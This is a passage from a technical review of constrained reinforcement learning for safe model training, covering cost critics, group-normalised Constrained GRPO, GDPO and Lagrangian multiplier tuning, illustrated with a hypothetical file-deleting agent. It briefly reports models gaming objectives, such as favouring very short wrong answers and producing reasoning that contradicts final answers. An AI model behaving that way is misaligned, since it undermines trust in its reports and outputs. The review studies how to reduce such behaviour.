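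Researchers now mainly use Safe RLHF as a starting point to modify. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the released cost model but subtracts the weighted cost from the reward before running PPO. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* keeps PPO and the separate cost advantages, but it replaces the preference-trained cost model and applies a fixed-weight penalty only while the batch's mean cost exceeds the budget. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* keeps the multiplier and the cost preferences but replaces PPO with direct training on preference pairs. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model's weights unchanged and trades off reward against cost during text generation. Of these four, only *Certifiable Safe RLHF* still needs a separate cost critic.

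### When harm comes several steps later

A cost critic is most useful when the harm appears long after the action that caused it. Suppose the disk agent works in five steps. It measures folder sizes, writes a list of items to delete, empties the trash, clears the browser cache, and finally deletes everything on the list. In 25% of sessions, the list wrongly includes the project folder. In 80% of those sessions, the agent deletes everything on the list without reviewing it and incurs a cost of 1. In the other 20%, it reviews the list first and takes the project folder off it. The violation rate is therefore 0.25 × 0.8 = 20%.

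The table shows a session in which the agent deletes the folder, assuming γ = 1 and an accurate critic. The last column shows what each step would get without a critic, if training compared the session's cost with the average cost of 0.2.

| Step | V_C before the step | Cost | A_C, w = 0 | A_C, w = 0.95 | A_C, w = 1 | No critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Measures folder sizes | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
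| 2. Puts the project folder on the list | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.77 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3. Empties the trash | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 4. Clears the browser cache | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 5. Runs the list without reviewing it | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Without a critic, the agent is penalized as much for emptying the trash as for putting the project folder on the list. When a critic is used, the predicted cost rises from 0.2 to 0.8 at step 2, and the harmless steps that follow get small or zero advantages. At w = 0, the critic separates the two mistakes, the bad list and the missing review, from the other steps.

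At w = 0.95 or 1, step 1 still gets a large cost advantage, although measuring folder sizes was harmless. This evens out over many sessions. At w = 1, step 1 gets +0.8 in the 20% of sessions that end in harm and −0.2 in the other 80%, which averages to zero. The errors in the last column also cancel in the average update. An accurate critic reduces the number of sessions needed for this averaging, which matters more as sessions get longer and more expensive.

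The critic also gives credit for repairs. If the agent reviews the list at step 5 and removes the folder, that step has a cost advantage of 0 − 0.8 = −0.8, so the update strongly reinforces it. At w = 0, the step that put the folder on the list still has a cost advantage of +0.6. Without a critic, every step of the session has a cost advantage of −0.2, including the one that put the folder on the list.

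A classifier that checks each command for rule-breaking wouldn't replace the critic here, because writing the list deletes nothing. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about robots. Its critic's target for a safe step is its prediction for the next step multiplied by a discount, so evidence of a failure moves back one step at a time and shrinks with each step. With a discount of 0.9, a certain failure three steps away counts as 0.73 and one a hundred steps away as 0.00003. With a discount of 0.99, the failure a hundred steps away still counts as 0.37. An agent that runs hundreds of commands would therefore need a discount very close to 1. The paper's experiments used simulated navigation, walking and manipulation, so applying the method to software agents is an extrapolation.

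When a rule can detect danger early, adding a cost to those earlier steps can partly replace the critic's predictions. *AutoCost* (2023) tested a cost on every step that brought a simulated robot closer to a hazard. With this added cost, PPO-Lagrangian came close to zero violations with satisfactory reward, but CPO's reward fell. For the disk agent, the equivalent would be a small cost whenever the deletion list includes a folder that the user didn't mention.

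### When a single score arrives at the end

A cost critic is less useful for chat, where a response usually gets a single cost after its last token. It can still supply a baseline for each prompt, so that a mildly harmful answer to a very provocative prompt isn't judged too harshly. This helps when there are few responses to compare, and Safe RLHF sampled only two per prompt. With a larger group, the group average can serve as the baseline. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses this average for robots that follow written instructions.

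A critic could also locate the point where a response turns harmful. Dai and colleagues describe a Beaver-v1 answer that began by refusing and then supplied harmful details. If V_C is −4 after the refusal and +3 after the harmful sentence, the one-step errors across that sentence add up to +7, while the refusal incurs no penalty. But learning these values from one score per response is hard, which is one reason GRPO has no critic.

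A third benefit of training a separate cost critic is that neither critic's predictions depend on λ. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* folds the cost into the reward, so a single critic can learn the value of reward − λ × cost. With exact predictions, this gives the same advantages as two critics, but the single critic's target changes whenever λ does. In the four-response example, the correct combined value is 0.35 at λ = 1 and 0.10 at λ = 2. If λ jumps from 1 to 2 and the critic still predicts 0.35, every response looks 0.25 worse than it should. If λ changes slowly, this error is small and a second critic may not justify the extra memory.

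### How a cost critic fails

As violations become rarer, the cost critic also has less to learn from. In Safe RLHF, the number of labelled pairs with two harmful responses fell from 13,687 in the first round to 1,973 in the third. If one session in a thousand ends in a violation, a critic that always predicts zero has a mean squared error of 0.001, and one that predicts the correct average has an error of 0.000999. Because these errors are nearly equal, minimizing the loss does little to move the critic's predictions away from zero.

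In the five-step example, suppose V_C is zero at every step. At w = 0, only step 5 gets a cost advantage, so the update does not penalize the bad list. At w = 1, every step gets the same advantage of 1, which is no more informative than having no critic.

V_C also lags behind the policy, because it estimates costs under the behaviour that produced its training data. Suppose the disk agent learns to save time by never reviewing its lists. The true expected cost after a bad list rises from 0.8 to 1, but the critic continues to predict 0.8 until it has been trained on enough new sessions. Old data can also make the critic overestimate the cost. Srinivasan and colleagues note that if the data include a reckless early policy, even a cautious action can look dangerous because reckless actions followed it. They therefore train their critic on rollouts in which the critic has already blocked the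 riskiest actions.

Underestimating cost is more dangerous than overestimating it, and training tends to favour underestimates. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains why this happens in methods that choose actions by their predicted cost. Suppose three actions all have a true expected cost of 0.20, and the critic predicts 0.12, 0.19 and 0.29. The predictions are right on average, but a policy that minimises predicted cost picks the first action, whose prediction is too low. That prediction then becomes part of the target for earlier steps, so the error spreads. The paper compared the predictions of SAC-Lagrangian, a method that reuses old data, with the average cost over 100 test episodes. The critic severely underestimated the cost, and the policy often exceeded its cost limit.

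A reward critic can tolerate such errors more easily. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) points out that a reward critic only has to rank actions correctly, whereas a method that compares predicted cost with a budget needs the predicted cost itself to be accurate. PPO-Lagrangian is less exposed to this problem because OmniSafe updates λ from the measured cost of the rollouts. If V_C is too low by the same amount everywhere, the cost advantages at w = 1 all shift equally and the expected update doesn't change. Uneven errors cause the harm, for example when the critic underestimates the cost of a bad list but is accurate elsewhere.

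*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) identifies underestimated costs as a key cause of constraint violations during training. Its method records risky regions and adds an artificial cost when the agent returns to them. The paper reports significantly fewer violations with about the same reward.

### Overestimating on purpose

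A more direct remedy is to bias the critic towards caution. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, train a critic Q_C(s, a) that predicts the probability of a catastrophic failure. To the usual squared prediction error they add this term, with a weight α:

(average Q_C over stored actions) − (average Q_C over the current policy's actions)

Minimising it raises the prediction for actions the policy now favours but has rarely tried. If the critic could store a separate value for every action, an action's prediction would change by α(p/q − 1), where p is its probability under the current policy and q is its share of the stored data. With α = 0.05, the prediction rises by 0.15 for an action the policy picks 40% of the time but that makes up 10% of the data. When p equals q, the correction is zero. The method therefore helps most when training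 reuses old data, and much less in standard PPO, where the data come from a very recent version of the policy.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues also use the critic to screen actions during training. The agent resamples up to 100 times until it finds an action whose predicted risk is below a threshold. If none qualifies, it takes the one with the lowest predicted risk. In simulated navigation, manipulation and walking, with four random seeds, this reduced failure rates during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, with similar or better task reward. CPO and a safety critic built from an ensemble also got close to zero failures, but later in training. The ensemble is the fairer comparison for the conservative critic because CPO did not screen actions.

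The method doesn't protect the agent at the start of training. Bharadhwaj and colleagues saw quite a few early failures even with a failure limit of zero, because the critic was still inaccurate. The critic learns only from an indicator of failure, so the agent has to fail a few times before the critic can predict failure.

### Using several critics

Several cost critics can be trained as an ensemble, and disagreement among them is a sign that their predictions may be unreliable. Both *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* and *Don't Trade Off Safety* replace the single prediction with an upper confidence bound, which is the ensemble's mean plus a multiple of its standard deviation. Suppose five critics predict costs of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 for the same action. Their mean is 0.30 and their standard deviation is 0.14, so with a multiple of 1 the bound is 0.44. This is over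 a budget of 0.4, although the mean is under it. However, the bound also rules out some safe policies.

Hou, Chen and Rui (2026), in *BCPPO*, leave the predicted cost alone and use the disagreement as a separate penalty in a form of PPO-Lagrangian. Five critics start from different random parameters and each trains on a random 80% of the samples. Their standard deviation σ for an action enters a hybrid advantage:

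norm(A_R) − λ norm(A_C + βhσ)

The function norm rescales its input over the batch to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The factor h comes from an option-pricing formula, but it is constant for fixed settings, about 0.0145 by default. With β = 0.15, the penalty is about 0.002σ. In the example with five predictions, it adds only 0.0003 to the cost advantage. The penalty would matter as much as the cost advantages only if the critics disagreed by hundreds of times the advantages' typical variation.

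Hou and colleagues compared BCPPO with six other methods on five simulated tasks, using five random seeds and an artificial cost with occasional spikes. The table shows the mean reward and then the highest average cost per step in any of 20 test episodes, averaged over the seeds.

| Task | BCPPO | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal1 (navigation) | 17.4; 0.17 | 18.8; 2.01 | 25.1; 1.70 |
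| Button1 (navigation) | 15.3; 0.25 | 14.8; 1.35 | 20.4; 1.46 |
| Push1 (pushing an object) | 0.72; 0.20 | 0.41; 1.33 | 0.31; 1.46 |
| Hopper (hopping) | 773; 0.013 | 3,498; 0.099 | 2,341; 0.015 |
| Ant (walking) | 1,287; 0.16 | 3,943; 0.54 | 4,574; 0.75 |

No other method had both a higher mean reward and a lower tail cost than BCPPO on any task. This is a weak standard, because a very cautious policy can meet it with little reward. On Hopper, CPO's reward was three times BCPPO's, with almost the same tail cost. BCPPO did better than PPO-Lagrangian on both measures on Button1 and Push1, but the 95% intervals did not favour BCPPO on both measures in any comparison with PPO-Lagrangian or CPO.

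It is also unclear whether the ensemble produced these results. BCPPO differs from the PPO-Lagrangian baseline in how it updates λ and normalises advantages, and Hou and colleagues did not retune the baselines for the artificial cost. Removing the disagreement penalty had mixed effects. On Ant, λ was above zero in only 0.1% of logged updates, and when λ is zero, the whole cost term, including the penalty, is zero.

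Hou and colleagues tested the penalty's effect more directly by making two copies of each saved policy and giving both the same single update, except that only one copy's update included the penalty. In the five cases where λ was above zero, actions with larger penalties tended to become less likely, with a rank correlation of −0.12 after controlling for predicted cost. An ordinary linear regression was inconclusive. They conclude that the penalty pushes a single update in the intended direction, but do not claim that it makes the final policy safer.

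There is better evidence that disagreement reveals gaps in the data. When Hou and colleagues deleted one region of the training data and retrained the critics, disagreement identified that region better than when they removed the same amount of other data. But critics can agree and all be wrong. If no rollout contains a violation, all five can learn to predict a cost near zero.

A cost critic therefore needs testing against measured costs from new rollouts. The 100 episodes that exposed SAC-Lagrangian's underestimates would be far too few for rare harms, because they would usually contain no violation, and a critic that always predicts zero would pass. Starting some test sessions in a state known to be dangerous, such as one where the deletion list already includes the project folder, would reveal the error much sooner.

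## Comparing costs within a group instead of training a critic

A group's average cost can serve as a baseline, just as its average reward does, so GRPO can apply a cost budget without a cost critic. Each iteration updates the Lagrange multiplier λ and the policy much as PPO-Lagrangian does, but computes the advantages directly from the rewards and costs within each group.

This computation both combines the cost with the reward and normalises by the group's mean and standard deviation. If these operations happen in the wrong order, λ can lose much of its effect.

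### Both orders on the disk example

The software can combine rewards and costs first, computing Sᵢ = Rᵢ − λCᵢ for each response and then normalising S within the group. This is the easiest way to add a cost to existing GRPO code, because only the reward changes. The software can instead normalise the rewards and costs separately and then compute norm(R)ᵢ − λ norm(C)ᵢ. The disk agent's normalised rewards are 1.26, 0.63, −0.63 and −1.26, and its normalised costs are 1.73 for A and −0.58 for the others.

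The last two columns of the table divide the normalise-first advantages by 1 + λ, as PPO-Lagrangian does.

| Response | Combine first, λ = 1 | Combine first, λ = 10 | Normalise first, λ = 1 | Normalise first, λ = 10 | Normalise first, divided, λ = 1 | Normalise first, divided, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: also deletes the project folder | −1.18 | −1.73 | −0.47 | −16.06 | −0.23 | −1.46 |
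| B: caches and temporary files | 1.52 | 0.66 | 1.21 | 6.41 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| C: trash only | 0.17 | 0.56 | −0.06 | 5.14 | −0.03 | 0.47 |
| D: a few old logs | −0.51 | 0.51 | −0.69 | 4.51 | −0.34 | 0.41 |
| Gap between B and D | 2.03 | 0.15 | 1.90 | 1.90 | 0.95 | 0.17 |

When the software combines reward and cost before normalising, a larger λ also increases the standard deviation it divides by. Raising λ from 1 to 10 therefore lowers A's normalised value only from −1.18 to −1.73, the lowest possible in a group of four. The gap between B and D almost disappears, so the update hardly distinguishes the most useful harmless response from the least useful one.

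Normalising first keeps that gap at 1.90 for any λ, but the penalty on A then grows without limit as λ increases. At −16.06, a few harmful responses could dominate the update. Dividing by 1 + λ prevents this but shrinks the reward signal by the same factor, so at λ = 10 the gap is 1.90/11 = 0.17, hardly better than the 0.15 from combining first. However, this shrinkage is known in advance and is the same in every group, whereas the shrinkage from combining first depends on how much the rewards and costs vary among the responses to each prompt.

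Combining first does preserve the trade-off between reward and cost that λ sets within a group, because it divides all four combined advantages by the same number. Normalising first changes that trade-off. In the disk example, it makes the update reinforce response A until λ reaches 0.73, instead of 0.53. It also makes the penalty for a violation depend on how rare violations are in the group, whereas the original Lagrangian counts every violation equally. If a fraction p of the responses break the rule, each of these responses has a normalised cost of √((1 − p)/p), which is 3.87 for one violation among sixteen responses and 1 for eight. A policy trained this way can still meet its budget, because the update of λ uses the raw costs, but it may earn less reward than the budget allows.

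### When the multiplier cancels

In one case that Han describes, combining first removes λ altogether. On a harmful prompt, let the reward be 1 − p, where p is the probability, according to a scoring model, that the response gives harmful help. The cost is also p, so the combined signal is 1 − p − λp = 1 − (1 + λ)p. Its deviation from the group mean is −(1 + λ)(pᵢ − mean(p)), and its standard deviation is (1 + λ) std(p). The factor 1 + λ appears in both and cancels:

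Aᵢ = −(pᵢ − mean(p)) / std(p)

For example, four responses with p = 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0 get advantages of −1.47, −0.29, 0.59 and 1.18, whether λ is 0 or 100. The update rule keeps raising λ while the policy is over budget, but the advantages on these prompts stay the same. When Han trained a model with this form of advantage, λ rose but held-out harm did not fall.

The cancellation occurs whenever the reward is a linear function of the cost within a group. In the disk example, reward and cost measure different things, so λ keeps some of its effect. Normalising reward and cost separately before combining them gives −(1 + λ) norm(p)ᵢ, which preserves the multiplier. Dividing by 1 + λ would cancel the multiplier again on these prompts, and λ could then affect training only by weakening the reward signal on the other prompts in the batch.

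### Constrained GRPO

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, analysed both orders and recommend normalising first. Their method, Constrained GRPO, uses an indicator cost for each rule. It keeps the penalty bounded by making the weights sum to 1. Training adjusts a score u for the reward and for each constraint, and a softmax function turns the scores into weights:

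λ_k = exp(u_k) / (exp(u_R) + Σⱼ exp(u_j))

The sum runs over the constraints, and the reward gets the remaining weight, λ_R = 1 − Σλ_k. With a single constraint, this is the same as dividing by 1 + λ. With several, raising one constraint's weight also lowers the others'. If there are two constraints and all scores are equal, the reward and each constraint get a third of the weight. If the policy can't meet one of the limits, that constraint's score keeps rising, and once it exceeds each of the other two scores by 5, the constraint gets 98.7% of the weight. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that an infeasible limit can stall progress on the others.

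Their main theorem describes how the update changes when one weight changes. For a single group, let ψᵢ be the gradient of the log-probability of response i. N_R is the group average of (Rᵢ − mean(R))ψᵢ, which is the update that the reward alone would produce before scaling, and N_k is the same quantity for cost k. Combining first gives the update

g = D/σ_S, where D = λ_R N_R − Σ λ_k N_k

and σ_S is the standard deviation of the combined signal S. Its sensitivity to the weight on cost k is

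∂g/∂λ_k = −N_k/σ_S + D · Cov(S, C_k)/σ_S³

The first term is the intended effect, a stronger push away from cost k. The second term arises because σ_S also depends on λ_k. It is a multiple of the entire update D, so changing one weight also rescales the reward and every other constraint. Normalising first leaves only −N_k/σ_k, where σ_k is the standard deviation of cost k in the group and does not depend on any weight.

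The full theorem also accounts for the softmax, in which raising one score lowers the other weights:

∂g/∂u_k = λ_k(∂g/∂λ_k − Σⱼ λⱼ ∂g/∂λⱼ)

Here the sum includes the reward. Combining first always makes this sum zero, because multiplying all the weights by the same number leaves a normalised signal unchanged. Combining first therefore doesn't cause coupling through both the softmax and the shared denominator at once, although Girgis and colleagues interpret the sum that way.

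The more important difference is how the weights vary between groups. Combining the components before normalising gives the normalised value of component j an effective weight of λⱼσⱼ/σ_S. In the disk example, raising λ from 1 to 10 lowers the effective weight on the cost from 1.46 to 1.05 and on the reward from 1.07 to 0.08. If only one component varies within a group, whether it is the reward or a cost, it gets an effective weight of 1 even if its λ is close to zero.

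### Gridworld and driving

In the gridworld experiments, a small weight produced an excessive response. An agent crosses a 10 × 10 grid to a random goal, where it earns a reward of 1. A fifth of the tiles are lava, and stepping on one incurs a cost. The agent's battery loses 5% per step, and letting it fall below 10% also incurs a cost, so the agent sometimes has to stop and recharge. Girgis and colleagues set both cost limits to 1% and trained each version with five random seeds.

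With combining first, both violation rates fell almost to zero early in training and stayed there, even though the multipliers were small, but the agent reached the goal less reliably. With normalising first, the agent used some of its violation allowance and learned more steadily. A test with fixed weights gave similar results. With combining first, a lava weight of just 0.01 kept the agent off the lava almost entirely, while with normalising first, its behaviour changed gradually as the weight rose. This fits the effective-weight formula, since a small penalty counts fully in any group where all the attempts reach the goal. Combining first, supposedly the worse method, was therefore safer here for an operator who cares only about the lava.

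In driving, combining first had the opposite fault. NAVSIM-v2 is a benchmark in which a model sees a traffic scene and plans the next four seconds. The overall score is zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the drivable area, drives in the wrong direction or ignores a traffic light. Otherwise it depends on progress, comfort and similar measures. Girgis and colleagues started with a three-billion-parameter vision-language model that already imitated human driving and trained it further with limits of 1% on the first three violations. Stage 1 uses 450 real scenes, and Stage 2 uses 5,462 synthetic scenes in which the car often starts badly placed and has to correct its course.

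| Method | Overall score, stages 1 and 2 | At-fault collisions | Leaves the drivable area | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.737; 0.536 | 1.4%; 10.5% | 10.9%; 18.8% | 0.72; 0.77 |
| Constrained GRPO, combining first | 0.743; 0.436 | 4.5%; 19.0% | 11.3%; 21.6% | 0.87; 0.94 |
| Constrained GRPO, normalising first | 0.774; 0.516 | 4.3%; 14.7% | 7.2%; 17.0% | 0.80; 0.86 |

When the reward and costs were combined before normalising, the drivable-area constraint took nearly all the weight during training and the reward's weight approached zero. The car still left the drivable area too often, and its progress kept rising. The likely reason is again that dividing by the standard deviation cancels the reward's small weight in every group whose sixteen plans all stay within the drivable area. When each was normalised before combining, compliance improved within about 1,000 steps.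 When collisions became more frequent at around step 2,500, the weight shifted to the collision constraint.

The limits mattered as well as the order. Normalising first with fixed weights, even ones tuned to the starting model's faults, gave scores of 0.623 and 0.385, below the starting model's 0.651 and 0.444.

Constrained GRPO has a higher overall score than PPO-Lagrangian in stage 1 but a lower one in stage 2. PPO-Lagrangian causes fewer collisions in both stages, with less than a third as many in stage 1, but it leaves the drivable area more often and makes less progress. No method in the table kept either collisions or departures from the drivable area within the 1% limit set for each. The scores are reported without a spread over random seeds, so small differences between them mean little.

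### Normalising first without a budget

The closest alternative to Constrained GRPO is *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which was developed for models with several rewards. GDPO normalises each reward within the group, adds the normalised rewards with fixed weights, and then normalises the sums over the whole batch so that the advantages don't grow with the number of rewards. It has no budget or adaptive multiplier.

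Liu and colleagues argue that combining scores before normalising them discards information. Suppose two responses are scored on two pass-or-fail tests and one response fails both. With their slightly different formula for the standard deviation, combining first gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether the other response passes one test or both. Normalising each test's scores first doubles the advantages to −1.41 and 1.41 if the other response passes both. In another of their examples, three responses score 1, 1 and 0 on one test and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. Their totals are equal, so combining first gives each an advantage of zero. With equal weights GDPO does too, contrary to what Liu and colleagues expect, because each response's two normalised scores add up to zero.

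The GDPO experiments still favour normalising first, at least modestly. A 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct format. Averaged over five runs, GDPO reached 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correctly formatted answers, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for combining the rewards first. Combining first without dividing by the standard deviation gave 29.3% accuracy and no correctly formatted answers.

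That failure matters for constraints because omitting the division is otherwise an attractive way to keep λ from cancelling, and Han's runs with a 10% budget omitted it. The failure plausibly came from the rewards' different scales. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so format had little influence on the update. A limit on format errors would have raised the weight on format until the model complied, but this experiment had no such limit.

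Liu and colleagues also found that fixed weights are a poor way to set priorities. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model to solve math problems in at most 4,000 tokens. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a set of hard competition problems, by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share clearly rose only when the weight was 0.25. The length limit was much easier to satisfy than correctness, so the model met it almost regardless of the weight.

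Their remedy was to give the length reward only to correct answers. With GDPO, this raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. The equivalent for the disk agent would be to reward freed space only if no unrequested files were lost. Response A's reward would then be 0, the same as under R − λC at λ = 1. Gating the reward this way did worse in other experiments. When Girgis and colleagues trained a model with ordinary GRPO, using the full driving score as the reward, it scored 0.612 in stage 1, below the starting model. Any violation sets that score to zero, so if most plans in a group break a rule, most of the rewards are zero and the model learns little about which plans were better.

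In *Faithful GRPO*, Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026) obtained a similar result with a constraint on reasoning quality. They trained a seven-billion-parameter vision-language model to answer questions about where things are in an image. After ordinary GRPO, the model's written reasoning contradicted its final answer 26.1% of the time. Their method sets minimum scores for consistency and for accurate descriptions of the image, and normalises before combining the advantages. It caps each multiplier at 5 rather than making them sum to 1, then rescales the combined advantages over the batch.

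| Method | Correct answers | Reasoning contradicts answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO, no quality reward | 65.2% | 26.1% |
| Combining first, quality rewards added | 65.0% | 4.2% |
| Combining first, quality rewards multiplied in | 63.5% | 19.6% |
| Normalising first, fixed weights of 1 | 66.3% | 1.1% |
| Normalising first, adaptive multipliers | 67.2% | 1.7% |

Adding the quality scores to the reward produced most of the improvement in consistency. Normalising before combining reduced contradictions further, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order, because the weights also differ and the combine-first versions omit one of the quality scores. Adaptive multipliers gave slightly higher accuracy than fixed ones and slightly lower consistency. This is reasonable for a limit, because the target was 95% consistency and a policy with 1.1% contradictions could lose some consistency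 and still meet it.

Kancheti and colleagues justify normalising scores before combining them by noting that combining first cancels any constraint score shared by all responses in a group. Normalising first also cancels it, because every response's constraint score equals the group mean.

### Critics on grade-school mathematics

Girgis and colleagues compared all these approaches on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They rewarded short answers, with constraints requiring answers to be correct, properly formatted and whole numbers. The format and whole-number constraints each required 99% compliance. The correctness requirement was 75% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 90% for the three-billion model and 95% for the seven-billion model. It varied by model because a target beyond a model's ability would make the problem infeasible. Each cell shows the share of correct answers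 on test problems and the average length in tokens.

| Method | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 60.4%; 347 | 64.2%; 753 | 89.1%; 328 |
| GDPO | 62.9%; 297 | 77.0%; 330 | 76.8%; 127 |
| Constrained GRPO, combining first | 64.0%; 247 | 75.1%; 335 | 73.1%; 120 |
| Constrained GRPO, normalising first | 71.2%; 293 | 80.2%; 350 | 88.7%; 257 |

Normalising before combining gave higher correctness than combining first at every model size, with a gap of 16 percentage points for the largest model. The problem with combining first was clearest in that model, which learned to give very short answers at the expense of correct ones. Training with GDPO had much the same result. GDPO has no requirement for correctness, so its lower scores are better evidence that such a requirement helps than that the order of the two steps matters.

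Constrained GRPO, which has no critic, was clearly better than PPO-Lagrangian for the two smaller models. At seven billion parameters, the methods were level on correctness, but Constrained GRPO gave shorter answers. The result at three billion may exaggerate the difference. PPO-Lagrangian's answers at that size were about twice as long as the other methods', and 24% had the wrong format, which suggests that the run failed to train properly and isn't a fair measure of the method.

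Constrained GRPO also needs less memory. In the driving experiments, PPO-Lagrangian's value network was a second three-billion-parameter model with a separate output for the reward and for each constraint. It trained for 200 steps before the policy started to change. These results are good evidence for omitting the critic when the policy is small and the cost arrives once per response. They are weaker evidence for omitting it with larger models, and the collision rates in driving favour the critic.

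They also give each mathematics answer or four-second driving plan a single overall score, so they don't test delayed harm, where a critic should help most. GSM8K doesn't measure harm. Its violations are wrong answers and missing format markers, which are common and easy to detect, so most batches contain plenty to learn from.

Girgis and colleagues report that the requirements were met on the training problems but not on the test problems. When normalising came first, correctness was 4, 10 and 6 percentage points below its target at the three sizes.

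### Robot control in imagined video

*SafeDojo* applies the normalise-first order to a robot arm that must move objects without touching obstacles. The robot practises inside a video model, which predicts what the camera would see after each movement, so collisions during training damage nothing. The policy makes sixteen imagined attempts from each starting scene. One network scores progress in each predicted frame, and another estimates the probability of hitting an obstacle at each step. The cost of an attempt is the average of its sixteen highest collision probabilities, and the budget is 0.2. The multiplier starts at 0.2 and is not part of a softmax.

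In simulation, the *SafeDojo* policy completed the task without a collision in 53.3% of attempts, compared with 45.0% for SafeVLA, an earlier constrained method that doesn't use a video model. When the obstacles were in places that neither method had trained on, the rates were nearly the same, at 49.6% and 49.5%. On a real robot, the *SafeDojo* policy completed 76% of attempts across five tasks, and 70% without a collision, though there were few trials. *SafeDojo* doesn't compare its method with combining first, so these results show that the approach can work in robotics but not that the order was responsible.

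Tests on a single task suggest that the multiplier's starting value matters a great deal. Collision-free success was 38% when the multiplier started at 0.1, 58% at 0.2, 48% at 0.3 and 26% at 0.6. Training lasted only 20 to 100 policy updates, and the multiplier changes slowly. If the cost exceeds the budget by 0.1, each update raises the multiplier by 0.005, so twenty updates raise it by only 0.1. With a starting value of 0.3, making the multiplier adaptive instead of fixed raised collision-free success only from 46% to 48%, and overall task success fell from 68% to 60%.

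The run that started at 0.2 ended with an average predicted cost of 0.10, half the budget. Even so, the robot completed 74% of its attempts but only 58% without a collision, so more than a fifth of its successes involved hitting something. The budget applied only to predicted probabilities in imagined videos, so meeting it did not show how often the arm would collide outside those videos.

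## Setting the strength of the penalty

A Lagrangian method raises the penalty weight λ while the policy is over budget and lowers it afterwards. OmniSafe gives the usual update rule:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(cost − d))

The cost is the average over the latest batch, and η is a step size. The max stops λ from going negative, because a negative λ would reward harm.

### How the multiplier overshoots

Suppose the disk agent deletes files it wasn't asked to delete in 30% of its sessions, and the budget is 10%. Let λ start at 0 with η = 2, and suppose each policy update lowers the violation rate by 0.25(λ − 0.4). The rate then stays steady when λ is 0.4 and rises when λ is smaller.

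| Update | Rate before | Change in λ | New λ | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | +0.4 | 0.4 | 30% |
| 2 | 30% | +0.4 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 3 | 20% | +0.2 | 1.0 | 5% |
| 4 | 5% | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0% |
| 5 | 0% | −0.2 | 0.7 | 0% |
| 6 | 0% | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0% |

The rule adds up past excesses, so λ keeps growing until the agent gets under budget. By then λ is at its peak of 1.0, two and a half times the weight needed. The agent then stays overcautious while λ comes down. If the run continues, λ falls too far, and after update 9 the violation rate is back at 16%.

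λ can rise much faster than it falls. A violation rate can't go below zero, so one update can lower λ by at most ηd, which is 0.2 here. With a budget of 1%, the maximum would be 0.02, and λ would need 30 updates to get from 1.0 back to 0.4.

Reducing the step size causes a different problem. With η = 0.5, the violation rate first rises to 42% and is still 21% after six updates. OmniSafe describes the same dilemma, in which a large step size or starting value can leave the agent with little reward and a small one can leave it over the limit. In *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022), increasing the step size sometimes reduced performance sharply, most of all for a method in which a neural network sets a separate λ for each situation. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this to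 generalisation, because changing the network's output for one situation also changes it for others, which amplifies the oscillation.

A large λ can also destabilize the policy updates. *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* (2026), a paper on automated driving, attributes exploding gradients in PPO-Lagrangian to a fast-growing λ. The observation comes from a single random seed with λ starting at 5, so it is weak evidence of how often the problem occurs. Dividing the combined advantage by 1 + λ limits the size of the updates, but λ can still oscillate.

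### Adding proportional and derivative terms

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020), by Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, treats the oscillation as a control problem. It borrows proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which engineers use to hold quantities such as temperature at a target. If e is the current excess, cost − d, the rule becomes:

λ = max(0, K_P e + K_I I + K_D D)

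I is the running sum of past excesses, and this sum can't go below zero. D is the latest rise in cost, or zero if the cost fell. Each K sets the strength of its term. When K_P and K_D are zero, this is the ordinary rule with η = K_I.

The proportional term, K_P e, scales with the current excess and falls to zero once the policy meets the budget. Setting K_P = K_I = 2 in the example gives violation rates of 20%, 10%, 5%, 5%, 7.5% and 10% after the six updates. The rate then stays between 10% and about 11%, and λ never exceeds 0.8.

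An *augmented Lagrangian* has a similar effect. It keeps the usual λ term and adds a penalty on the square of the excess e, so the total weight on the cost becomes λ plus a multiple of e. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) reports that this made λ oscillate less and brought the policy within its limit sooner.

Stooke and colleagues found that PID control damped the oscillations and improved compliance, but later results are mixed. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID control and an ordinary Lagrangian method, even after a lot of tuning. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) criticises PID control for needing new settings in each environment.

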